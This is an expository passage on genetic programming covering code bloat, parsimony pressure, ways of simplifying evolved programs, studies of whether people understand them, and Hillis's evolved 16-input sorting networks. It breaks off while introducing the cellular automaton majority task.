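Five programs with sizes from 10 to 50 have an average size of 30 and an average fitness of 14. The covariance of size and fitness is 24 and the variance of size is 200, so c is 24/200, or 0.12.

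| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness − 0.12 × size | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 17.1% | 10.8 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 13 | 18.6% | 10.6 | 20.4% |
| 30 | 13 | 18.6% | 9.4 | 18.1% |
| 40 | 15 | 21.4% | 10.2 | 19.6% |
| 50 | 17 | 24.3% | 11.0 | 21.2% |

The expected average rises by 24/14, from 30 to about 31.7, without the penalty and stays at 30 with it. The largest program is still the most likely parent because it does better than expected for its size. The 40-point program has the second-best score but falls to fourth place because a straight line through these five programs predicts a score slightly above 15 at that size.

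The cancellation is exact only when selection is proportional to fitness. If the system instead draws two programs at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the fitter one, the expected average is 37.6 without the penalty and 30.8 with it.

The covariance and variance change as the population does, so Poli and McPhee recalculate c in every generation. Poli and colleagues describe tests on the 6-multiplexer in which different versions of the method held average program size at 150 points over 500 generations, raised it by one point per generation, or made it follow a sine wave. The method doesn't control what the programs are made of, however, so a population that stays at 150 points can still consist mostly of idle code.

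### What a penalty costs

Most systems keep c constant, and it is easy to choose a bad value. If c is too small, programs bloat anyway. A value of 0.3 is too large for the five programs above. It would give them fitnesses of 9, 7, 4, 3 and 2, so the worst program at the task would become the most likely parent and the best would become the least likely. Runs like this converge on tiny, useless programs.

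Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, found that parsimony pressure worsened average performance in many cases. The poor averages came from what they called "failed" populations, which obscured the good results in others. The main risk of parsimony pressure was therefore that a run would fail completely, rather than that every run would do slightly worse. Someone who can do several runs may be able to discard the failed ones.

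The timing of the penalty also matters. Kelly reports in *Out of Control*, without figures, that Koza got poor results when he applied it early. This makes sense, because useful code often has to accumulate before it improves a program's score. In the spiral task, a half-built calculation of the radius gains no hits, and a penalty would make it a disadvantage. By the end of a run, there is a working program, and a cut that ruins it immediately lowers its score.

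Hard limits on program size avoid the problem of choosing c but distort the population in another way. When a child exceeds the limit, many systems copy its parent into the next generation instead. Programs close to the limit have oversized children most often, so they are copied most often, and the population fills with programs just under the limit. Poli and colleagues suggest giving the oversized child a fitness of zero instead, or trying the crossover again.

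A penalty may also help against overfitting, where a program fits its fitness cases too closely and does badly on new data. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* describes a version of the covariance penalty for this purpose. The method detects overfitting by measuring how well the programs' scores on the fitness cases correlate with their scores on separate data. It depends on shorter programs overfitting less, which isn't obvious. Code that is idle on every possible input can't affect how a program handles new data, so any benefit must come from limiting the code that does something.

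### How much of it is idle

Langdon's 15,495-point program was more than 99 percent idle, but it came from a population that had already been perfect for dozens of generations. Banzhaf and Bakurov measured more ordinary runs, with 100 programs over 100 generations, on five sets of real data, including house prices and the strength of concrete. They compared the outputs of all the subtrees in each program and replaced large subtrees with smaller ones that gave the same results. This shrank the programs by half to two thirds on average, so by this measure that share of the code was idle.

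They also tried replacing subtrees with smaller ones that gave approximately the same results, which made the programs 10 to 20 times smaller. Because these replacements changed what the programs did, the reduction doesn't show that 90 or 95 percent of the code was idle. The best programs got worse, and in one example the rougher versions shrank to a single point, which was of little use. In *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025) more carefully describe the extra code as having only a marginal effect on behaviour.

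Even the lower figure depends on the data. Banzhaf and Bakurov treated two subtrees as equal if their rounded outputs agreed on all the training cases, so code that affects the program's answer only on other inputs would count as idle. Langdon didn't have this problem, since his 64 fitness cases covered every possible input. Banzhaf and Bakurov's method can also miss idle code, because it only looks for replacements already in the same program.

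In *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, Trujillo (2026) calls bloat one of the main obstacles to interpreting evolved formulas and suspects that any evolutionary search guided by scores will produce it. His system builds formulas step by step from small pieces instead of evolving them. Given a suitable set of starting pieces, it consistently recovered the exact formulas behind several test problems on which standard genetic programming struggled.

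Idle code is only part of what makes these programs hard to read. Langdon's typical program from generation 400 had 111 working points, and one from generation 500 had 141. A hand-written 6-multiplexer without IF takes 22 points, or 25 if NOR has to stand in for NOT. Removing all 15,384 idle points would therefore still leave a program more than four times as long as the hand-written one. Langdon's count of working code includes anything that can reach the output, even if it makes no difference there, like the redundant (AND D3 D1) in the multiplexer fragment.

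## Simplifying evolved programs, and whether people then understand them

People can remove some of the surplus code in an evolved program without first understanding the program. The methods differ in how much they remove and in whether they guarantee that the shorter program behaves like the original.

A small made-up example shows the differences. The task is to count the corner points in a grid of X by Y square tiles, where neighbouring tiles share corners. A single tile has 4 corners, and two tiles side by side have 6. The fitness cases are the 100 grids with 1 to 10 tiles along each side, and a run has produced this program of 21 points, in which MAX returns the larger of its two arguments:

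```
(+ (+ (+ (* X Y) (* X (- 3 2)))
      (+ Y 1))
   (MAX (- Y Y) (- X 10)))
```

It gives the right number for all 100 grids.

### Rewriting without changing the answer

Koza described an editing step in his 1992 book. One of its rules works in any domain. When a function has only constants as arguments, the computer works out the result and puts it in the function's place, so (- 3 2) becomes 1. Other rules depend on the function set. Here they would include that (- Y Y) is 0 and that (* X 1) is X, and for Boolean programs that (AND X X) is X. Applying such rules until none of them fits leaves 15 points:

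```
(+ (+ (+ (* X Y) X) (+ Y 1))
   (MAX 0 (- X 10)))
```

Each rule holds for all values of the variables, so apart from rounding, the edited program gives the same output as the original on every input. But the rules have to suit the function set. For example, dividing X by Y and then multiplying by Y gives X in school algebra, but with Koza's patched division it gives 0 whenever Y is 0.

Editing is quick, but it removes only the redundancy its rules describe. None of the rules above would have simplified the 11-multiplexer program, where a test was redundant because of another test higher up the tree. Editing during a run can also harm the search: according to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012), practitioners found that it can lead to premature convergence, in which the population settles too early on similar programs. A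 likely reason is that idle code protects working code from crossover and supplies material for new programs.

Wider algebraic laws can do more than this, but the order in which a computer applies them starts to matter. Leaving the MAX part aside, the program computes XY + X + Y + 1, which is equal to a product:

```
XY + X + Y + 1              9 points
X(Y + 1) + (Y + 1)          9 points
X(Y + 1) + 1(Y + 1)        11 points
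(X + 1)(Y + 1)              7 points
```

A simplifier that accepts only shorter versions stops at the first line, because the expression has to get longer before it can be reduced to the last line.

Equality saturation avoids having to choose. It stores all the versions at once, in groups of expressions that the rules have shown to be equal. Larger expressions refer to a group and not to any one member of it. Once Y + 1 and 1(Y + 1) are in the same group, every expression that contains one of them also counts as containing the other, and the computer doesn't have to copy anything. It keeps applying all the rules to everything until nothing new appears or it runs into a limit on time or memory. Then it extracts the smallest version, which here has 13 points:

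```
(+ (* (+ X 1) (+ Y 1))
   (MAX 0 (- X 10)))
```

If equality saturation runs to completion, it finds the smallest version of a program that its rules allow. A shorter program may still exist if a useful rule is missing. De França and Kronberger used the method to remove surplus constants from evolved formulas. For example, 2(3X) has two constants where 6X needs only one. They found that current systems usually produce such surplus, according to Aldeia, de França and La Cava (2024) in *Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing*. The method's drawbacks are the computing time and the need to write the rules by hand.

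All of these methods are exact, meaning that they don't change a program's output on any input. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* that such methods therefore can't make a program more accurate on new data. The 13-point program still contains the MAX part, so it gives 54 corners for a grid of 12 by 3 tiles, when there are 52.

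### Deleting parts and rerunning the tests

Helmuth and colleagues used a cruder method. The computer deletes a random part of a program, runs what is left on the fitness cases, and keeps the deletion if every result stays the same. Then it tries another deletion.

In the tile program, the MAX part can be deleted this way because it returns 0 for every grid that is at most 10 tiles wide. The multiplication by (- 3 2) can also be deleted. That leaves XY + X + Y + 1, which has 9 points. The method can't shorten this to (X + 1)(Y + 1), because no deletion turns a sum into a product, but the program now gives the right answer for the 12 by 3 grid. If the program had been calculating a bill with a real surcharge above 10 units, deleting the MAX part would have ruined it without changing its score on the fitness cases.

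Helmuth and colleagues measured how often each of these things happens. Their programs were in Push, a language designed for evolution. Push programs run with their instructions in any order, so deleting instructions never makes a program invalid. They took 899 evolved programs, each of which passed all its training cases on one of 24 introductory programming exercises. They simplified each program 100 times with each of five versions of the method, trying 10,000 changes each time. Most programs shrank to half their size or less.

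Simplification raised the share of programs that passed a separate set of tests, not used in the run, from 65 to 76 percent. Among the simplified versions of programs that had failed these tests, 34 percent passed, while only about 1.3 percent of the simplified versions of passing programs failed. Most of the repairs came from simplifications that produced very small programs, of fewer than about 25 points. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that the large programs contained patches for individual training cases rather than a general method.

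The 1.3 percent is an average, and the risk for a particular program can be much higher. Five of the six programs evolved for an exercise called Double Letters consistently passed the separate tests after simplification. For the sixth, only 37 of 100 simplified versions passed under one version of the method, and 45 of 100 under another. The deletions are random, so a second attempt on the same program may go differently. Spector and Helmuth (2014) had found in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* that repeated attempts produced programs of different sizes. Someone who has spare test data can therefore simplify a program several times and discard the versions that fail.

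It is unclear how far these figures apply to other systems. Unlike trees, programs in this version of Push don't tend to bloat during a run, and Helmuth and colleagues recommend the method firmly only to users of their own system. Also, deleting part of a numerical formula nearly always changes the output a little, so a rule that requires identical results would leave most formulas almost unchanged.

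Some projects combine exact removal with deletion by trial. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) evolved whole machine learning algorithms and published the raw code of the best one alongside a cleaned version. Automatic analysis of the code had found instructions that made no difference, including one that filled a variable with random numbers. For other algorithms, the researchers tested which instructions they could remove or reorder. The main article shows only simplified code, so its readers don't see the code as it evolved.

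Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025), in *DiSciPLE*, evolved Python programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. Each program computes a list of features, and a linear formula weights and adds them. Their simplifier first removes code that doesn't affect the returned result. It then drops any feature whose weight is less than 5 percent of the largest weight, which can change the estimates. A weight depends partly on the units of its feature (a distance in metres gets a weight a thousand times smaller than the same distance in kilometres), so this cutoff makes sense only if the features are on a common scale.

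### Replacing pieces that behave alike

For numerical formulas, Aldeia and colleagues relaxed the requirement that simplification leave the results unchanged. Their system replaces a subtree, or piece of a formula, with a smaller one whose outputs are nearly the same. To find such pairs quickly, it runs every subtree on the training data, converts the list of outputs into a 256-bit key, and stores the subtree under that key.

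The key comes from 256 random directions in a space with one dimension per training case. A bit is 1 if the list of outputs, seen as an arrow in this space, points to the positive side of the corresponding direction. Two arrows at an angle θ to each other get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π, so they share the whole key with probability

```
(1 − θ/π)^256
```

Two arrows one degree apart have about a 24 percent chance of sharing a key, and at five degrees the chance is less than a tenth of a percent. Arrows of different lengths that point the same way always share a key, so the system also checks that the new piece's outputs are within a fixed tolerance of those of a piece already stored under that key. If they are, the system replaces the new piece with the smallest one under that key and adjusts the constants in the formula again.

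In the tile example, the MAX part gives the same output for every training grid, so a single constant would replace it. But XY + X + Y + 1 would turn into (X + 1)(Y + 1) only if some program in the run had happened to contain the product. Nobody has to write the rules, because the table collects them as the run goes along, and Aldeia and colleagues found many familiar algebraic identities in it. (They also mention an exact relative by Burlacu and colleagues, which gives two trees the same key when simple rules show them to be equal, as with X + 1 and 1 + X.)

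Aldeia and colleagues tested the method on six sets of real data, with 30 runs of each version per set. Although they simplified every new program during the run, the final formulas were no smaller than without simplification. Their explanation is that removing redundant pieces made room under the size limit, which evolution filled with more useful ones. The version that worked from the leaves upwards had significantly lower errors on new data for three of the six sets, and the version that worked from the top down for only one.

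On five of the six sets, the formulas did become simpler by another measure. This measure assigns each operation a weight, such as 2 for addition, 5 for a sine and 9 for a logarithm, and multiplies it by the total complexity of the operation's arguments. Nesting an expression inside two sines adds only two to its size but multiplies its complexity by 25.

The tolerance was always 0.01. On the yacht data set, where the errors were closest to that figure, the top-down version did worse during the runs than no simplification. A difference small enough to ignore in one problem can be most of the signal in another.

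### Keeping several sizes

A search can also put off the decision about how small is small enough. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both error and size and better on one of them. The Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of programs that no other program found so far dominates. For the tile task it might look like this, with the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) taken over the 100 training grids:

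| Program | Points | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 42.25 | 1 | 27.7 |
| XY | 3 | 12.7 |
| XY + 12 | 5 | 4.1 |
| (X + 1)(Y + 1) | 7 | 0 |

The 9-point and 21-point programs aren't on the front, because the 7-point program is just as accurate and shorter. Someone who looks at the whole list can see that the last two points in the 7-point program give it a perfect score, and that adding more doesn't improve accuracy.

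With real measurements, the error never reaches zero, which makes it harder to choose a program. More accurate formulas are often larger. In *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025), fitting the constants more thoroughly improved the predictions but made the runs longer and the formulas larger. The front also includes only programs that the run found, and a formula on it can still be wrong. For example, XY + 12 has a small error on the training grids, but it gives 10,012 corners for a grid of 100 by 100 tiles, which actually has 10,201.

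When several programs solve all their training cases, the shortest seems more likely to handle new cases too. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) gives figures for 18 benchmark tasks. Of all the programs that the search accepted and that solved their training cases, an average of 79.9 percent also handled new cases perfectly. The figure was 84.3 percent for the final simplified program of each run, and 100 percent for the final programs of runs that reached the smallest size found in any run. Choosing a program this way takes many runs, because a single run doesn't show whether it has reached that size.

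### What readers make of short formulas

The tile task has two short correct formulas, and a person can explain both. In (X + 1)(Y + 1), there are X + 1 columns of corners and Y + 1 rows. In XY + X + Y + 1, every tile contributes its lower left corner, which leaves X corners along the top, Y down the right side, and one at the upper right. The second formula is two points longer, but this matters much less to a reader than knowing that the program counts corners. XY + 12 is the shortest of the three but has no such explanation, because it is right for only 10 of the 100 grids.

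Short formulas can also combine quantities that don't belong together. In *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) evolved rules for spacing out patients' appointments at a clinic. The simplest rule that people use gives patient number i the time iM, where M is the average length of a consultation. Ordinary genetic programming may just as well produce i + M, which is just as short but adds a patient's number to a quantity of minutes. Zhang and colleagues let evolution combine quantities freely, then repaired each rule by changing as few functions and variables as possible to make the units agree. In simulated clinics, the repaired rules did better than the hand-designed ones. Consistent units let a reader say what each part of a rule measures, though they don't explain the rule.

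A search can reward readability only if someone turns it into a number, and size is a convenient proxy. Virgolin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, looked for a better measure. They surveyed people about mathematical formulas and fitted a model to the answers. The model, itself a simple weighted sum, scores any formula for interpretability. They then ran genetic programming with two goals, accuracy and a good interpretability score, and report significantly better results than with the usual goals of accuracy and small size.

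This brings human judgement into the search indirectly. During the run, the model scores formulas in place of the people who took the survey, and the search may find formulas that score well for reasons those people would not have accepted. A score calculated from a formula alone also can't reflect what the variables stand for or what a particular reader knows. For example, (X + 1)(Y + 1) gets the same score whether or not the reader has heard about the tiles.

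### Michie's criterion

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, set a more demanding standard by distinguishing three levels of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner must teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the data. Koza's spiral formula easily meets the strong criterion because it is written entirely in symbols, but that criterion doesn't require a reader to understand the formula.

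Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned Michie's idea into an experiment. They define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can classify new cases after studying the program briefly and then putting it away. The programs came from inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, and not from evolution. A typical one, with English words in place of the logical signs, looks like this:

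```
p(A, C)  if  p1(A, B) and p1(B, C)
p1(A, B) if  father(A, B)
p1(A, B) if  mother(A, B)
```

So A is a p1 of B if A is the father or the mother of B, and p is the relation "grandparent".

In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog worked through four such programs with a family tree. For each program they answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between two given people, and tried to give p a meaningful name. Every student saw two programs with the helper relation p1 and two without it. The programs used the words "father" and "mother" for some students and q1 and q2 for others.

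In the next table, size is the number of symbols, with each relation name and variable counted as one. Each score is the average number of correct answers out of seven.

| Relation | Symbols without helper | Symbols with helper | Score if named correctly | Score if named incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
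| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

A program's length was a poor guide to how well students understood it. The helper relation cuts the great-grandparent program to a quarter of its length, but Muggleton and colleagues found only a marginally significant benefit from it (p = 0.09), among students who saw q1 and q2 and answered the questions before naming the relation. The ancestor program is short in both versions, yet students averaged 4.2 correct answers on it, against 6.2 for great-grandparent. It is recursive (p appears in its own definition), so a reader may have to apply the rule several times to answer one question. All the students did this program last, so some may have been tired, but practice should have helped them.

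On every program, students who gave a correct name scored higher. That doesn't prove that finding the name helped, because students who are good at logic would probably do well at both. But in a pilot study with 16 students in London, some wrote down a name before being asked and then answered the questions, which suggests the name made the work easier. Once readers recognise p as "grandparent", they can stop following the rule and use what they already know about families. Some pieces of the spiral formula, however, are hard to name at all.

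The second experiment tested Michie's criterion. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented branch of chemistry with the same structure as the family tree, so that participants couldn't use their knowledge of families. Participants who saw only examples failed to work out the relation, but those who saw the rule found by a learning system called Metagol could apply it correctly to new cases. This rule therefore met Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

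The test measures only whether people can predict outcomes, though, and someone could apply the chemistry rule perfectly without knowing why the substances behave that way. Still, the result suggests that people can easily use a relation that is hard for them to discover, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from evolved programs. But the rule was very short, and the result doesn't show whether people could do the same with an evolved formula of 150 points.

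### Explanations from a language model

If a formula stays hard to read after simplification, someone can ask a language model to explain it in ordinary sentences. Xu, Liu and Ong (2025), in *EvoSpeak*, did this for rules that decide, in a busy workshop, which machine a job should go to and which job a machine should take next. Each rule calculates a priority score from quantities such as processing time, transport time and the amount of work in a queue. Xu and colleagues gave evolved rules to ChatGPT, which described the patterns in them and also wrote new rules for the next run to start from. (The new rules tended to be more complex and longer than random ones, an awkward side effect in a system meant to make rules clearer.)

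The plan for the experiments includes a check of whether the explanations are clear, useful and faithful to the logic of the rules. The paper prints one sample of ChatGPT's output, but no such check, either of its truth or of how well readers understood it. Readers can do some of the checking themselves, because the sample quotes several of the rules it describes. It puts one of them, labelled i3, under a heading about slack and due dates, and claims that this rule improves routing by using slack and transport times. Slack is the spare time a job has before it becomes late. With one redundant comparison removed, the rule is:

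```
  max(transport, processing)
× (min(max(operations left, next processing + transport),
       max(transport, processing))
   + queue work + transport)
× max(min(max(queue length, transport), queue work), processing)
```

Slack does not occur in it, and neither does a due date. Transport time does, so the explanation is half right.

A more accurate account is easy to give. The rule combines six quantities, none of which can be negative, only by adding, multiplying and taking the larger or smaller of two. So raising any of the six can never lower the score. This is far from a full explanation, but it lets a person predict something about how the score will change. The rule also compares a number of operations with a length of time, the sort of mismatch that Zhang and colleagues set out to repair, so part of it may have no sensible meaning for ChatGPT to find.

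Another of the quoted rules subtracts a queue's length from itself in two places and divides a processing time by itself in three. Koza's editing rules would have replaced these expressions with 0 and 1 before anyone tried to explain them. ChatGPT described the rule as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work, and did not mention the redundant expressions. Its description mainly lists what the rule takes into account, and a foreman who read it could not work out which of two jobs the rule would put first.

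Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may introduce inaccuracies. Someone could have caught the mistake about slack by changing a job's slack and seeing that the score stayed the same. For a fuller test, researchers could borrow the method of Muggleton and colleagues. They would give one group the explanation without the rule, show them pairs of jobs, and count how often they choose the same job as the rule. A second group would see only examples of the rule's past decisions. To pass the test, the explanation would have to help its readers match the rule more often than the second group does.

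## Sorting procedures that their author could not explain

People who simplify or annotate an evolved program hope that there is an explanation to find. Danny Hillis came to doubt that there was one for the sorting programs he had bred. Hillis cofounded Thinking Machines Corporation, whose Connection Machine had 65,536 small processors working at once. Around 1990 he used it to breed procedures for sorting 16 numbers. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990) describes the experiments.

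### Sorting with a fixed list of comparisons

The procedures were sorting networks. A sorting network takes a fixed number of inputs, each on its own line, and consists of a list of comparators. The comparator (i, j) compares the numbers on lines i and j and puts the smaller on line i and the larger on line j. Because the list doesn't depend on the numbers, sorting networks suit hardware that does many steps in parallel, such as graphics processors.

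*Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) gives this network of five comparators for four numbers, shown here with an example. Comparators in the same layer don't affect each other, so they can work at the same time.

```
                      4 2 3 1
layer 1: (1,2) (3,4)  2 4 1 3
layer 2: (1,3) (2,4)  1 3 2 4
layer 3: (2,3)        1 2 3 4
```

This network is easy to explain. The first layer finds the smaller and the larger number of each pair. Then (1,3) compares the two smaller numbers, so line 1 gets the smallest, and (2,4) compares the two larger ones, so line 4 gets the largest. Only the two middle numbers can still be out of order, and (2,3) puts them in order.

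A short list of comparators is much harder to find for 16 numbers. Bose and Nelson needed 65 in 1962 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, got down to 63 in 1964. In 1969 Shapiro found a network of 62, and later that year Green found one of 60, which was still the record when Hillis began.

### Breeding the sorters and their tests

Hillis used a genetic algorithm, a close relative of genetic programming that breeds strings of symbols instead of program trees. Each individual had 60 places for comparators and, like an animal with paired chromosomes, carried two versions of each place. The network got one comparator where the two versions matched and both where they differed. Networks could therefore have 60 to 120 comparators, and they became shorter as more of their paired versions matched.

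Most of the best networks known for 16 inputs began with the same 32 comparators, so Hillis started every network with these and filled only the remaining places at random. He scored each network by the share of test sequences it sorted, and the better half of the population bred. With 65,536 networks and up to 5,000 generations, the best result had 65 comparators, no better than Bose and Nelson's.

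Hillis saw two reasons for this. First, once the population had a reasonable network, it was hard to improve that network without first making it worse. (*Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019) describes the same problem, in which reaching a better design may require going through designs that are longer or sort fewer inputs correctly.) Second, after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the tests no longer showed which networks were better.

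So he also bred the tests, in a second population that he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences. It was paired with the network at the same position on a grid and scored a point for every sequence that the network failed to sort. If many networks had the same weakness, test sets that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. The best network from these runs had 61 comparators, one more than Green's.

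Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, complains that Hillis's article has no tables or graphs comparing different settings and that its judgements seem intuitive. The complaint is fair, since Hillis reports consistently better and faster results with parasites but not how many runs he did. Some runs lasted tens of thousands of generations, although by his account those with fixed tests usually got stuck within a few hundred. This makes it hard to judge how much the parasites helped, but anyone can test the 61-comparator network itself.

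### Why zeros and ones are enough

*An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (Harder, 2020) states the zero-one principle, which is that a network of comparators sorts every input if and only if it sorts every sequence of zeros and ones. A network with 16 inputs can therefore be checked completely with 65,536 tests, even though 16 different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders.

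To prove this, suppose a network gets some sequence wrong, so that its output has a larger number b before a smaller number a. Suppose it runs again on the same sequence, but with a 1 in place of every number that is at least b and a 0 in place of every smaller one. When a comparator compares a 0 and a 1, the 0 stands for the smaller number, so both digits go where the original numbers went. When it compares two equal digits, their order makes no difference. So at every step, each line holds the digit that stands for the number it held in the original run. The output has a 1 where b was and, after it, a 0 where a was, so the network also fails on a sequence of zeros and ones. Therefore, a network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones correctly sorts every sequence of numbers.

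The four-input network needs only 16 tests. After its first two layers, the lines can hold only 0000, 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 or 1111. Five of these are already in order, and (2,3) turns 0101 into 0011, so the network passes all 16 tests.

The check has to be complete, because a network can come very close to passing and still be bad. This one also has five comparators:

```
(3,4)
(1,3) (2,4)
(2,3)
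(3,4)
```

The network sorts 15 of the 16 sequences and fails only on 1011, where the 0 on line 2 cannot reach line 1. With four different numbers, it fails whenever the smallest starts on line 2, which is a quarter of the possible orders. Ten random tests, with repeats allowed, would miss the failing sequence slightly more than half the time. A parasite containing 1011 would score against this network in every generation.

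A full test of a 61-comparator network takes about four million comparisons, which a computer can do easily. Hillis points out that such exhaustive tests are possible. He doesn't report the result for this network, but he printed it as a diagram, so a reader can run the test. Surviving the evolutionary run would not show that a network sorts every input correctly, because each network faced only its parasite's 10 to 20 sequences in each generation.

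### What Hillis meant

In *Close to the Singularity*, a chapter of John Brockman's 1995 book *The Third Culture*, Hillis described an evolved program that put things in alphabetical order. He said it was perfect and more efficient than anything he could have written by hand, but he couldn't explain how it worked. He called it an "obscure, weird program". He had not called any of the networks in his 1990 article inexplicable.

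In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview filmed in 2016, he recalled that he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but could not tell a story that explained why they sorted numbers perfectly. He added that such a program may not be understandable in that sense.

It is not quite clear that Hillis was talking about the published networks, because the 1995 account fits them badly. In that account, the programs start as entirely random instructions, the best tenth breed, and crossover exchanges subroutines. In the published experiments, he supplied more than half of a 60-comparator network at the start, the better half of the population bred, and there were no subroutines.

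But in *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, another part of the 2016 Web of Stories interview, Hillis said that "those sorting programs" became much better when he evolved test cases against them, as the article describes. In *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of *Out of Control*, Kelly also wrote of random instructions, but the result he described, one step short of the best human design, matches the 61-comparator network. So Hillis probably meant the networks and simplified the details for a general audience. He may also have bred other sorting programs that he never published.

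In 1995 Hillis gave two reasons to rely on a sorting program he couldn't explain. He could test it, and it came from a line of hundreds of thousands of programs that had done the job. The ancestry is a much weaker reason than the test, because a program can be faulty even if its parents were perfect, and a sorting network's ancestors only had to do better than their neighbours to reproduce.

Hillis extended the argument to a program that flies an aeroplane, and noted that passengers trust human pilots without knowing how their brains work. That trust rests on training and long experience, as with the crayfish's escape circuit. Nobody has an equivalent of the zero-one principle for flying that would reduce all possible flights to a list someone could check.

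### Could the network have an explanation?

Hillis's suggestion is about whether the network can be explained, which is different from how briefly it can be described. A list of 61 comparators may well have no shorter description, but an explanation doesn't have to reproduce the list. As with the multiplexer, a complete check already lets us predict the network's output, but we still lack a reason why these particular comparators are enough. The table of all 65,536 tests is a reason of sorts, but it is vastly longer than the network.

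Green's network is a good comparison because a person designed it, with little or no help from a computer. Yet almost 50 years later, Sergeev (2018) knew of no publication that analysed its structure. He explained it in a few pages in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks sorting 16 elements*.

The network opens with 32 comparators in four layers of eight, which extend the first two layers of the four-input network. Each of the 16 lines can be labeled with four binary digits. The first layer compares lines whose labels differ only in the first digit and sends the larger number to the line with the 1. The next three layers do the same for the second, third and fourth digits. After all four layers, changing a 1 to a 0 in a label always leads to a line whose number is no larger, so the smallest number must be at 0000 and the largest at 1111.

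Of the other lines, four have three 1s in their labels, six have two, and four have one. Every line with two 1s has at least three lines above it, namely 1111 and two of the lines with three 1s. So the second and third largest numbers must be on lines with three 1s, and Green's network sorts those four lines to find them. It also sorts the four lines with one 1 to find the second and third smallest.

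That leaves a middle group of eight: the six lines with two 1s, the smallest number from the four lines above them, and the largest from the four below. The network compares the six in pairs with opposite labels, such as 0011 and 1100. The larger number of each pair is at least as large as everything on the lines with a single 1, because each of those lines lies below one label or the other. The three larger numbers join the one from above, and the three smaller ones join the one from below. The network sorts these two groups of four and merges them. The comparators add up as follows:

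```
32  opening
10  sort the lines with three 1s and the lines with one 1
 3  compare the six middle lines in opposite pairs
10  sort the two groups of four in the middle
 3  merge them
 2  compare the ends of the middle group with their neighbours
--
60
```

The 32 comparators that Hillis supplied were evidently this same opening. If evolution left them unchanged, Sergeev's account also explains more than half of the 61-comparator network, and only 29 comparators remain unexplained. These 29 have to sort only 168 different patterns of zeros and ones, because after the opening a line with a 1 can never lie below a line with a 0. A patient person could follow all 168 patterns through them by hand. This would check the network rather than explain it, but it would show what each comparator fixes.

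Hillis didn't say how long he had tried, or whether he had looked for stages of this kind. He wanted a causal explanation, whereas Sergeev's account is closer to a record of what the network has established at each point. Showing that no short explanation exists would require ruling out every possible one, and Hillis gave no argument that did this. It seems more likely that nobody looked long enough. Still, Green presumably worked in stages because people do, and evolution doesn't require stages. The last 29 comparators might work only through a string of coincidences, with no explanation shorter than a list of the cases.

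### Later searches

A few years later, Koza, Hutchings, Bade and colleagues (1997) used genetic programming proper to evolve a sorting network for seven items, which they described in *Evolving Sorting Networks using Genetic Programming and Rapidly Reconfigurable Field-Programmable Gate Arrays*. The network has 16 steps, the fewest possible. This is two fewer than a network in a 1962 patent and the same number as Floyd and Knuth's.

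Later computer searches did find 16-input networks with 60 comparators. Sergeev cites three such searches, from 1995, 2002 and 2013. Their networks are structured differently from Green's and contain much less of the 32-comparator opening, so his explanation doesn't simply carry over to them. *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists another, which Dobbelaere's own search program found independently. Its last three layers, 11 comparators in all, are identical to those in Green's network, so the other 49 must leave the numbers in a state that those layers can finish sorting. Someone trying to explain the network could start from that requirement.

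As of April 2025, when Dobbelaere last updated his list, nobody had found a network of 59 comparators or proved that 60 was the minimum. The best proven lower bound was 57. Running a network on every sequence of zeros and ones shows whether it sorts, but proving a minimum requires ruling out every shorter network. Harder used a large computer search to prove the minimums for 11 and 12 inputs, which are 35 and 39. He then checked the record of the search with a second program, which he had formally proved correct.

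## Cellular automaton rules that were explained only with new concepts

Hillis could read every comparator in his sorting networks but could not explain how the networks worked. A few years later, researchers associated with the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico evolved programs that looked even harder to explain, because each was only a string of 128 bits. They discovered how the best ones worked, but only after they stopped studying the bits.

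### A vote that no cell can count

A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all update at once by the same rule. Here 149 cells form a ring, and each is 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its three nearest neighbours on each side. In the majority task, also called density classification, the ring starts in a random state. Within 298 steps, every cell must settle on whichever state was more common at the start. The number of cells is odd, so there are no ties.

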